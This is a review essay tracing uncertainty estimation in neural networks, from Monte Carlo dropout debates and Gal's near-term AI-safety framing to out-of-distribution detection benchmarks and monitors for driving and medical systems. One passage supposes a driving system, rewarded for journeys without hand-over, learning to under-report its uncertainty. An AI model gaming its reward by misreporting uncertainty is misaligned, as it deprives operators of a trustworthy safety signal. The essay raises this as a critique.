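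Four years later, Andrew Foong, David Burt, Yingzhen Li and Richard Turner at Cambridge found a case in which it was a concern. Their paper, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), examines inputs that lie between two clusters of training data. For example, a medical model trained on patients aged 20 to 30 and 70 to 80 should be less sure about a patient of 50. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and Monte Carlo dropout cannot be less sure about the patient in between than about patients in both groups.

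The reason is visible in the formula for the variance. Let hidden unit $k$ have input weights $u_k$, offset $b_k$ and output weight $v_k$, and let dropout act on the hidden units. The switches are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p) \sum_k v_k^2 \,\max(0,\; u_k^\top x + b_k)^2$$

Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex, and so is the sum of the terms. A convex function cannot peak between two points, so the model's variance at age 50 is at most the larger of its variances at 30 and 70. This holds whatever the weights, so more data or longer training would not change it. Foong and colleagues proved a similar but more restricted result for networks that give each weight an independent Gaussian.

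Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same networks, and the Gaussian process that the networks approach as they widen, both gave larger uncertainty in the gap. This showed that the Bayesian model was adequate and that the faster approximation had removed the uncertainty. An input in a gap is awkward for anyone hoping to use the variance as an alarm, because each of its features may lie within the range of the training data, which makes it look ordinary.

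Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Gal, by then at Oxford, defended simple approximations in *Liberty or Depth* (2020). They argued that when a network's weights are modelled as independent Gaussians, extra layers make up for the missing correlations between weights. In a network with two linear layers, for example, two input weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ may both feed a later weight $v$. The output then depends on the products $w_1 v$ and $w_2 v$, which rise and fall together because they share $v$, even if all three weights are independent. They proved several results of this kind, showing that a deep network with independent weights can produce much the same distribution over functions as a shallower one with complicated correlations between its weights. They also examined small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared simple with structured approximations in large ones, and concluded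 that adding depth was a reasonable substitute for a more computationally demanding approximation.

The two groups agree about more than the exchange suggests. Foong and colleagues had themselves proved that with a second hidden layer, both dropout and independent Gaussians can represent almost any pattern of uncertainty, including a peak in the gap between clusters. They still objected that training may not find such a solution, because deeper networks in their experiments often missed the uncertainty between clusters. Foong and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, since a proof that a good approximation exists does not show that minimising the KL divergence will reach it, and an operator has only the network that training produced. Still, the comparison in large networks is useful evidence that a more elaborate approximation would not automatically do better.

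### "Is MC Dropout Bayesian?"

By 2021 dropout had become a common way to estimate uncertainty in medical imaging, where it had a reputation for requiring little extra work. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Loïc Le Folgoc and colleagues, several of them at Imperial College London, largely rejected the view that dropout performs approximate inference. They argued that it changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the original model's posterior. On problems simple enough to solve exactly, they found that dropout's predictive distribution gave the true model a probability of zero.

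In the one-weight example, the exact posterior is a single bell curve centred near the true slope, and it narrows as data arrive. The dropout distribution has two spikes, one at zero and one at the fitted weight. With noisy labels, the fitted weight almost never equals the true slope exactly, so neither spike falls on the true slope. Gal and Ghahramani had described the dropout distribution's many peaks as an advantage, because they let it capture relations between weights that a single Gaussian would miss. Le Folgoc and colleagues replied that the peaks come from dropout's on-off switches and would be there whatever the true posterior looked like.

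In a wide network, the peaks matter less for predictions. With 100 switches, the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, as sums of many small independent parts do. The objection that dropout alters the model is harder to answer. *Deep Insights* nearly conceded it in 2016, when it suggested that one reason for its mixed results might be that the dropout rate is part of the model and not of the approximation. If so, an engineer who changes the rate also changes the assumptions behind the uncertainty, and no amount of data will show which rate the engineer should report.

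Gal's practical advice in the thesis relied less on the theory. He recommended ranking a new input's uncertainty against the validation set instead of interpreting the number on its own. A predictive standard deviation of 5 is alarming if nearly all the validation examples have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but unremarkable if most of them lie between 10 and 15. This ranking is useful if the spread of the passes is larger for inputs the network is likely to get wrong, even if the spread is not a good approximation of the posterior.

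## How uncertainty was presented as a safety contribution, 2016 to 2019

In a short section of his thesis called "Model uncertainty and AI safety", Gal argued that ranking inputs by uncertainty improves safety only if the most uncertain inputs are then handled differently. When he announced the thesis on his website in October 2016, he listed this discussion first among its new material. The safety argument came after the dropout method, which he had published the year before.

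### Gal's definition of AI safety

In *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, Gal counts as AI safety any potentially life-threatening situation in which people hand control to an automated system. His examples are medical recommendations, drones, self-driving cars and the control of critical systems. He adds high-frequency trading because it could destabilise whole economies. He calls this interpretation "rather different" from others in the field, which mostly concern reinforcement learning, and cites Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking as a contrast. He is concerned with models that learn from labelled examples and then give a wrong output for some input.

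Gal was therefore open about the limits of his claim, and his thesis gave readers no reason to think that dropout would stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. If anything, he made the distinction too sharply, since the speech recogniser that Amodei and colleagues proposed to test was the sort of model he had in mind.

The thesis describes three cases. In the first, a system that reads MRI scans is given input outside its training data and makes an unreasonable suggestion, which sways the expert using it. A warning that the system is "essentially guessing at random" would let the expert disregard the suggestion. The other two cases are a self-driving car and critical infrastructure such as a nuclear power plant. Engineers can sometimes prove before deployment that a rule-based program works as intended. Gal thought this was not possible for learned systems, so their designers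 needed a plan for handling uncertain outputs during operation. He suggested passing the input to a person, or running a quick, simple model on everything and a slower, more elaborate one only where the simple model's output was uncertain.

### The white trailer

In May 2016 a driver died while using an assisted driving system, the first such death. The system's perception software had failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from the bright sky. Gal used the crash to show how a small error can become fatal. In the kind of car he describes, a neural network labels the parts of each camera image, and a separate set of rules decides what to do, for example "if there is a cyclist to your left, do not steer left". Even a sound rule fails if the network has labelled the cyclist as road.

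Gal argued that when one of the car's components makes a mistake on an input it cannot interpret, the components that depend on it process the mistake as if it were correct. If the first component also reported its uncertainty, the later ones could detect the problem. The car could then slow down or, as he proposed, alert the driver to take over the steering.

The argument assumes, first, that the uncertainty signal is high when the network is dangerously wrong and low nearly all the rest of the time. If a camera takes ten images a second and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, the driver gets 36 false alarms an hour. The system can also miss real errors because, as the previous section explained, Monte Carlo dropout can be too confident about an input that lies between clusters of training data.

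Gal's proposal also depends on someone being able to act on the signal in time. Kendall's blog post *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough, We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI* quotes the manufacturer's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer. This partly supports the proposal, because an alarm could have made an inattentive driver look up. But a driver who has not been watching the road needs time to understand the situation before responding, and the proposal gives no estimate of how early the alarm would have come.

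Gal's other examples differ widely in how safely the system can hold back when it is uncertain. A sorting machine that cannot read a postcode can put the letter aside for as long as necessary. Nobody can review a high-frequency trading program's orders one at a time, but the program can withhold an unusual order. A car at speed has no equally harmless option, because braking hard for a trailer that isn't there may cause a crash.

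The remaining assumption is that the system is not working against its users. This was reasonable for the networks Gal was discussing, which label images and do not plan. But the same network produces both the mistake and the warning, so the warning's reliability depends on how the network was trained. If engineers trained a driving system end to end and rewarded it for long journeys without a hand-over, it could earn more reward by reporting less uncertainty, even if it drove no better. This would be reward hacking, and it would make the reported uncertainty unreliable as a safety signal.

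### Passing uncertainty down the pipeline

Seven Cambridge engineers, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), gave the fullest statement of the safety case in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The title echoes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues, and the paper likewise sets out open research problems with examples. It borrows less of the content. It cites the earlier paper for the point that metrics and loss functions are hard to specify without unintended consequences, and adds its own example of a car designed only to avoid collisions, which would never move. McAllister and colleagues offer this as advice on choosing metrics, and do not claim that uncertainty estimates would solve the problem.

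McAllister and colleagues organised the paper around the themes of safety, interpretability and compliance. For safety, they wanted each component to recognise unfamiliar situations. Interpretability meant that a passenger could ask why the car had suddenly moved left and be told that it was giving a cyclist more room. Compliance covered obeying the law and accepting a passenger's reasonable requests, such as slowing down. The last two themes were partly about trust, since the researchers thought people would not use a car that was safe but did not feel safe.

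Their main proposal is that every component should accept and produce probability distributions instead of single answers. In their example, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across its path. The perception component detects the vehicle but not its flashing indicator or its position in the turning lane. An ordinary pipeline passes on "not indicating" as a fact, so the prediction component does not predict a turn. A Bayesian pipeline may make the same mistake, but it also passes on the probability of error.

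Some invented numbers show how this could change the decision. Suppose the perception component gives a probability of 0.3 that the indicator is flashing. Vehicles turn 90% of the time when it is flashing and 5% of the time when it is not. The probability of a turn is then

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.305$$

The ordinary pipeline rounds the 0.3 probability that the indicator is flashing down to "not flashing", and so estimates a 0.05 probability that the vehicle will turn. If driving on into a turning vehicle has a loss of 100 and braking has a loss of 10, the expected loss from driving on is 5 in the ordinary pipeline and 30.5 in the Bayesian one, so only the Bayesian car brakes.

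This version of the argument doesn't need an alert driver, because the car itself responds. But it does need probabilities that are about right, whereas an alarm only needs dangerous inputs to rank above ordinary ones. If an overconfident perception component had reported 0.03 instead of 0.3, the expected loss from driving on would have been about 7.6, and the Bayesian car would have driven on as well.

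McAllister and colleagues acknowledged most of the difficulties. Existing approximations could understate variance, and errors from several approximations might accumulate along the pipeline. Passing uncertainty forward as a set of samples was of limited use in real time. They knew of no research on how a component that predicts traffic should handle uncertain inputs. Kendall was blunter in his slides for the paper, writing that "Models often underestimate uncertainty", but he still concluded that safe autonomous vehicles needed Bayesian deep learning. The paper is best read as a research agenda, because the junction was hypothetical and no experiment compared the two pipelines.

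### Accuracy, unfamiliar scenes and speed

Kendall and Gal (2017) provided measurements in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. The paper opens with the trailer crash and an image classifier that had labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal write that the systems would likely have avoided disaster if they had been highly uncertain about these predictions.

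Their technical contribution was to estimate both kinds of uncertainty for every pixel. They obtained the epistemic part from 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. For the aleatoric part, they gave the network a second output, $\hat\sigma_i^2$, the variance it expects in the data at pixel $i$, and trained it with a loss of the form

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\frac{\|y_i - \hat y_i\|^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat\sigma_i^2\right]$$

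where $D$ is the number of pixels. Nobody has to label the uncertainty. If the network's depth estimate is wrong by 4 metres, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 8, and a variance of 16 reduces it to 1.9. If the estimate is wrong by only half a metre, raising the variance from 1 to 16 increases the loss from 0.1 to 1.4. The network therefore learns to predict high variance where it tends to make large errors, and those pixels then have less influence on training. In the experiments, Kendall and Gal used a version based on absolute errors, which usually works better for images.

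They tested the method on road scenes (CamVid), indoor scenes (NYUv2) and depth estimation from a single photograph (Make3D). The score for the first two is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap as a percentage of the total area the two cover.

| Model | Road scenes, overlap (higher is better) | Indoor scenes, overlap (higher is better) | Depth, relative error (lower is better) | Depth, root mean square error (lower is better) |
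|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

The gains were small, and on one measure of depth the combined model did worse than the baseline. Most of the improvement came from modelling aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal attribute this to the large datasets, which leave little epistemic uncertainty to model. The scores also measure accuracy on familiar kinds of scene, not how well the model warns about unfamiliar ones.

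Kendall and Gal also tested their trained networks on images from another dataset. When the network trained on road scenes received indoor scenes, its average epistemic variance rose from 0.00136 to 0.0118, almost nine times as high. For the depth network, it rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty, because aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their depth results support this, since aleatoric variance changed only from 0.485 to 0.461. In the road-scene network, however, the aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

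Two details limit how an engineer could use this result. A depth network trained on a quarter of the data had an average epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar scenes, while one trained on all of it averaged only 4.87 on unfamiliar scenes, so an alarm threshold chosen for one network could be useless for another. The figures are also averages over every pixel in a dataset, and they compare scenes as different as streets and kitchens. They don't show whether the variance would rise when a network badly misreads one region of a road scene, such as a white trailer in front of a bright sky.

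It is unclear whether the trailer should have produced aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues, including Kendall and Gal, give an over-exposed image as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty would have been aleatoric if the trailer and the sky were nearly identical in the camera image, in which case more training data might not have removed it, and epistemic if the network had seen too few trailers from the side. Neither paper reports testing a network on images of the crash, so there is no evidence that either kind of uncertainty would have been high.

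Speed was another obstacle. The network took 150 milliseconds to process an image on a powerful graphics processor. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out in 2015 that dropout passes can run simultaneously, which would add no delay, but this network needed too much memory for that. Fifty passes often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds. McAllister and colleagues use 30 metres a second as the speed of a car near the legal limit. At that speed, the car would travel 225 metres before the estimate was ready, more than twice the typical range of its laser sensor, which they put at about 100 metres.

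Aleatoric uncertainty added almost no computation, so only it was fast enough for a car, but Kendall and Gal considered it unable to detect unfamiliar scenes. They saw the problem and left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research. Yet in the same paragraph they wrote that the two disasters "could have been averted by real-time Bayesian deep learning tools", which is a stronger claim than their experiments support.

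### Safety as a motive and as a research question

The abstract of Gal and Ghahramani's original dropout paper presents the work as a way to represent uncertainty without losing accuracy or adding much computation, and does not mention safety. The introduction, however, already suggests passing uncertain inputs to a person, in a post office or a nuclear power plant. *What my deep model doesn't know*, a poster on the same work (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), recommends the same for "critical systems". It lists this as one of three uses for practitioners, along with diagnosing faults in a model and saving computation. The 2016 thesis added the name "AI safety" and a fuller argument.

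Gal (2016) promised concrete examples of the safety settings in a later chapter of the thesis, *Applications*. The survey in that chapter includes machine translation, the alignment of brain scans, DNA chemistry and computer vision for cars. Some of the results are encouraging for safety. In a system that worked out a car's position from a photograph, uncertainty rose with the size of the error and with distance from the training images. In a study of aerial photographs, discarding the most uncertain pixels raised accuracy on the rest. This was the closest example to handing uncertain cases to a person, but nobody took over the discarded pixels, and none of the surveyed studies tested whether a person who received a warning made a better decision.

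Gal said even less about safety in his talks. In a 2017 lecture, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, he listed "Easily fooled (AI safety)" among the weaknesses of deep learning, and paired safety with interpretability as one of three opportunities that uncertainty opened up. The experiments he then showed were about learning from fewer labels. A network that chose which handwritten digits a person should label reached 5% error after 295 to 355 labels, depending on how it chose, compared with 835 for random selection. He also showed results on diagnosing melanoma from a handful of images. In his thesis he had classed this kind of work as an application "beside AI safety". When he presented his paper with Kendall at a conference that December, his slides mentioned anomalies, adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) and small datasets, but not the crash described at the start of the paper.

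Others also connected Gal's work to safety. An award profile from Innovators Under 35 described his field as a way for machines to predict their own mistakes in areas such as driving and medicine, where an error could be fatal. In September 2017 a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, recommended Gal's thesis for what the user fairly described as its discussion of "practical near term AI safety". The post drew one comment, about an apparently missing link. One post is weak evidence of how alignment researchers received the work, but it shows that a reader on their forum distinguished this kind of safety from the longer-term kind.

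Most of these texts gave safety as a reason to want uncertainty estimates, but their experiments tested something else. McAllister and colleagues made safety their subject but included no experiments. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), from Oxford, combined a focus on safety with experiments. It starts from the lack of safety guarantees for driving networks and examines uncertainty in a network that controls the car directly.

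Aravantinos and Schlicht, two researchers in the German car industry, thought that the field still had not explained the connection between uncertainty estimation and safety. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), they quote Kendall and Gal's statement that epistemic uncertainty is needed to understand unfamiliar examples, and complain that the explanation stops there. They call the supposed link to safety a "gut feeling". They also point out that safety engineering treats safety as a property of the whole car, so no technique can by itself make a neural network safe.

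Aravantinos and Schlicht did see a use for uncertainty estimates in detecting faults while the car is running. Engineers would first list the faults that matter, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, since a general tendency to be wrong is too vague to design for. Other engineers would decide how the car should react to each fault. The remaining task is to measure what share of the faults the uncertainty estimates detect, known in the industry's safety standard as diagnostic coverage. If a network misses a pedestrian in 1,000 test images and its uncertainty exceeds the threshold for flagging a fault in 900 of them, the coverage is 90%, and the engineers have to decide whether the car can tolerate the other 100. Aravantinos and Schlicht thought this more promising than establishing whether the uncertainty values were realistic, because a fault detector only needs those values to fall on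 the right side of a threshold.

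## Detecting inputs unlike the training data, 1994 to 2025

Engineers had wanted a fault detector of this kind since at least the early 1990s. Christopher Bishop, then at Aston University in Birmingham, wrote in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) that many industries were slow to use neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He thought one important source of error was novel input, which differs significantly from the training data. He proposed a numerical measure of novelty and tried it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Gal raised the same problem with his dog classifier 22 years later, but Bishop's solution did not require a distribution over weights.

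### A density fitted to normal data

Bishop used a probability density to measure how unlike the training data an input was. The method fits a function $p(x)$ to the training inputs, without their labels, so that it is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. If $p(x)$ is below some threshold for a new input, the network has had few similar examples to learn from, and its output is suspect.

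In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, applied the idea to medical signals at Oxford. They modelled the normal states of a system as a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(x) = \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of the $j$-th bell curve, $\Sigma_j$ describes its width and shape, and $\pi_j$ is the share of the data it accounts for. Their program grew the mixture during training and then used the same threshold to screen new data, which left fewer settings to choose by hand. They used it to detect epileptic seizures in a recording.

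Novelty detection needs only plenty of normal data, whereas an ordinary classifier would need many recorded seizures. It also suits jet engines, because most of them are healthy and the next fault may be one that nobody has seen. In *Novelty detection in jet engines*, Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues considered $p(x)$ the best statistical description of normality and analysed engine vibrations, aiming to model it. Nairac, Townsend and colleagues, from Oxford and Rolls-Royce, built a diagnostic system with a module that learned only from normal examples and scored how unusual the shape of a vibration signature was. In *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms*, Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues proposed a similar process to point out areas of an X-ray to a radiologist, which is close to what Gal later wanted for MRI scans. By 2014, when *A review of novelty detection*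 was published, also from Oxford, the field was established and its applications included critical systems.

In the engine work, $x$ was a list of features that the engineers had extracted from the signal. Problems began when researchers applied the same rule to raw images.

### House numbers that looked more normal than the training data

By the late 2010s, deep generative models could estimate a density for a whole image from its pixels. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher densities to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flags low densities would therefore have been less likely to flag the house numbers than photographs of the kind used in training. Nalisnick and colleagues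 found the same reversal with several other pairs of datasets.

Many researchers treated this as a defect of deep generative models. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, written at Cambridge, replied that a perfect model would do the same. Their example needs only one dimension. Suppose the training data come from a standard bell curve, $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, and the model has learned it exactly. The log-likelihood it gives to a point is

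$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

The average of $x^2$ over the training distribution is 1, so the average log-likelihood there is −0.92 − 0.5 = −1.42. Unfamiliar data drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.01)$ have the same mean but a much smaller variance, so their average log-likelihood is −0.92 − 0.005, or about −0.92. They score higher because they all lie near the peak of the density. Using low density to flag unfamiliar inputs therefore gives an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

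Nalisnick and colleagues had themselves suspected that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

A model can, surprisingly, give a high density to a kind of image that was absent from its training data. Zhang and Wischik explain this by pointing out that in high dimensions, a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no data, because it takes up so little of the space. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each came independently from a standard bell curve, nearly every sample would lie in a thin shell about 55 from the origin, and almost none would lie near the middle. Yet the density would be highest at the origin, at about $e^{1536}$ times the density on the shell.

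### Comparing two densities

Zhang and Wischik distinguish outliers from out-of-distribution data. An outlier is a point that the training distribution would rarely produce, and low density is a reasonable sign of one. Out-of-distribution data come from some other distribution, which may produce perfectly ordinary-looking points. To detect them, one should compare how well the two distributions explain the input:

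$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A standard theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no test catches more of the unfamiliar inputs at a given rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio therefore also gives the best possible AUROC. In the one-dimensional example, it reverses the verdict of the density:

| Input $x$ | Density, training distribution | Density, other distribution | Likelihood ratio |
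|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 3.99 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.397 | 2.42 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.381 | 0.044 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.242 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Points near zero are now the suspicious ones, and the AUROC rises from 0.06 to 0.94. The ratio also fits into Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs comes from the other distribution, the probability that a given input does is

$$P(\text{out} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, \mathrm{LR}(x)}}$$

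With $\alpha$ at one in a hundred, even the most suspicious point in the table has only a 9% chance of being out-of-distribution.

Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and Wischik show that several existing detectors amount to different guesses at it. Bishop assumed it was constant, so that unfamiliar inputs were equally likely to appear anywhere. The likelihood ratio then reduces to his original rule of flagging low densities, which makes good sense for a sensor that can break in many ways. Other researchers represented $p_{\text{out}}$ with a large collection of miscellaneous photographs, or with a model of an image's local texture or background.

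Generative models tend to give simple images a high density, so Joan Serrà and colleagues added each image's compressed size in bits to $\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Suppose an image of a house number scores −6,000 and a photograph scores −8,000. If the house number compresses to 4,000 bits and the photograph to 7,000, the corrected scores are −2,000 and −1,000, so the house number is now rated less like the training data than the photograph. The corrected score is a log-likelihood ratio in which $p_{\text{out}}$ halves with every extra bit of compressed size.

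Zhang and Wischik are right that the likelihood ratio is more than a workaround. But using it requires an engineer to describe the unfamiliar data in advance, and in the cases that matter most for safety, that data may be of a kind nobody thought of. They leave open how well a guess that works for one kind of unfamiliar data works for others.

### Distances in feature space

Gal's group at Oxford tried to estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network. Monte Carlo dropout needed dozens of passes through a network, and a deep ensemble needed a pass through each of several separately trained networks. Joost van Amersfoort, Lewis Smith, Yee Whye Teh and Gal (2020) called their single-pass method deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ).

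DUQ drops the softmax. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of $n$ features, $f(x)$, and each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, a moving average of the features of its training examples. A learned matrix $W_c$ adapts the features to the class. The score for the class falls off with distance from the centroid:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty. The score is 0.61 when the scaled distance equals the length-scale $\sigma$, and 0.01 at three times that distance. Unlike softmax outputs, the scores need not add up to one, so a network trained on dog breeds can place a picture of a cat far from every breed and give it a score near zero for all of them.

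This works only if the network gives cats different features from dogs. Training encourages a classifier to ignore anything that does not help to separate the classes, so the network may map cats to the same features as dogs, a problem known as feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the size of the gradient, the rate at which the summed scores change as the image changes, close to a fixed value. The penalty discourages the network from ignoring changes in its input or responding too strongly to them.

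After training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, DUQ detected handwritten digits as unlike its training data with an AUROC of 0.955. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.861 and an ordinary softmax network scored 0.843. A generative model with a likelihood ratio scored higher than DUQ, at 0.994.

Jishnu Mukhoti, Andreas Kirsch and colleagues, including van Amersfoort and Gal, simplified the approach in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), first released in 2021. They kept the softmax and ordinary training. To prevent feature collapse, they used a network with residual connections, which pass a layer's input on alongside its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. These are meant to keep distances between features roughly proportional to distances between images. After training, they fit a Gaussian to the features of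 each class in one further pass over the training data. For a new input, the density of its features under the mixture of these Gaussians measures epistemic uncertainty. When that density is high, the entropy of the softmax measures aleatoric uncertainty.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, DDU had an AUROC of about 0.98, which matched an ensemble of five networks and beat DUQ's score of about 0.94. When the training set was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DDU scored about 0.88 on house numbers and the ensemble about 0.80. DDU did less well on images that more closely resembled the training data, with an AUROC of about 0.91 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100.

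DDU in effect uses Roberts and Tarassenko's Gaussian mixture, but with features learned by the network instead of chosen by an engineer. It takes little more computing time than an ordinary prediction, compared with seven and a half seconds for the driving network. Whether it solves the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the features and on how "unfamiliar" is defined.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

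House numbers are easy to recognise as different from photographs of animals, but the term "out-of-distribution" covers much more. Taken literally, it includes a week in which the dog website receives more photographs of spaniels than usual, even if no single photograph is strange. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticised the definition of out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution and separated four meanings: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. A blurred photograph of a dog belongs to a transformed distribution, while a photograph of a cat belongs to the complement of the dogs. They worried that people would show progress on one kind and believe they had made progress on all four, and they gave researchers a template for stating which shifts their work covers.

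The choice of test data adds to the confusion. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) points out that the set of possible unfamiliar inputs is infinite, so researchers use another dataset as a stand-in. An AUROC of 0.98 therefore measures how well a method separates one particular pair of datasets.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector is for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) describes earlier work as trying to detect classes absent from the training data, and more recent work as trying to detect failures, including those on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. If a network trained only on summer photographs correctly labels a dog in the snow, a detector meant to catch failures should not flag the image, but one meant to catch any change in the data should.

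In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for failure detection in safety-critical systems. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and say that a monitor should reject all others. Even a detector that identifies unfamiliar data perfectly can accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which is dangerous, and reject unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right, which makes the system less useful. In one of their examples, brightening CIFAR-10 images reduced a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still labelled more than 80% of them correctly.

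To see how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no others. They combined three training sets with new classes, altered images and adversarial images to make 27 datasets, and tested two networks on each. For new classes, every flagged image was an error, because a network cannot correctly label an image from a class it was not trained on. Even so, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and it was lower still for altered and adversarial images.

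The share of errors that a detector catches also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier that is 95% accurate on familiar images processes 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It makes 500 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 95% of all errors. If only 100 images come from new classes, the detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. A car or a hospital scanner probably receives far more familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones, so benchmarks with many unfamiliar images may make detectors look much safer than they are.

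Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the rankings changed with the goal. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar data. The researchers also noticed that monitors are usually fitted to all the training data, including examples the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms.

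Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring how many faults the monitor catches, as Aravantinos and Schlicht had asked. This is better than measuring AUROC against house numbers, but the tests still need unfamiliar data, since a monitor tested only on errors on familiar data might miss the cat. Guérin and colleagues also want unfamiliar images in the tests, so someone still has to decide which ones to include.

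### A classifier that never needed to know what a dog is

Li, Lu and colleagues made the broadest criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argue that a classifier trained only on certain classes often lacks the information to recognise inputs from others, so a better scoring rule won't help. Tim Rudner, a co-author, had earlier developed Bayesian methods with Gal.

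In one experiment they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The task had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the features. The AUROC for detecting dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537, barely better than guessing. DDU's Gaussians measure something very similar, but this network lacked DDU's safeguards against feature collapse, so the experiment does not refute DDU directly.

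Li and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the error any detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with this advantage, and with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult test. They call the shortfall from a perfect score irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

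A second experiment showed that the features often contain useful information that is hard to isolate. Keeping only the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

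Detectors that rely on the softmax have a different weakness, since they measure uncertainty about which familiar label to assign. Uncertainty may be high for a photograph that contains both a desk and a keyboard, even though it comes from the training distribution. On images with several valid labels, the AUROC against unfamiliar images was only about 0.6. Uncertainty was also no higher for unfamiliar pictures of striped textures than for ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and found that these also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Results were worse for text, where a model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

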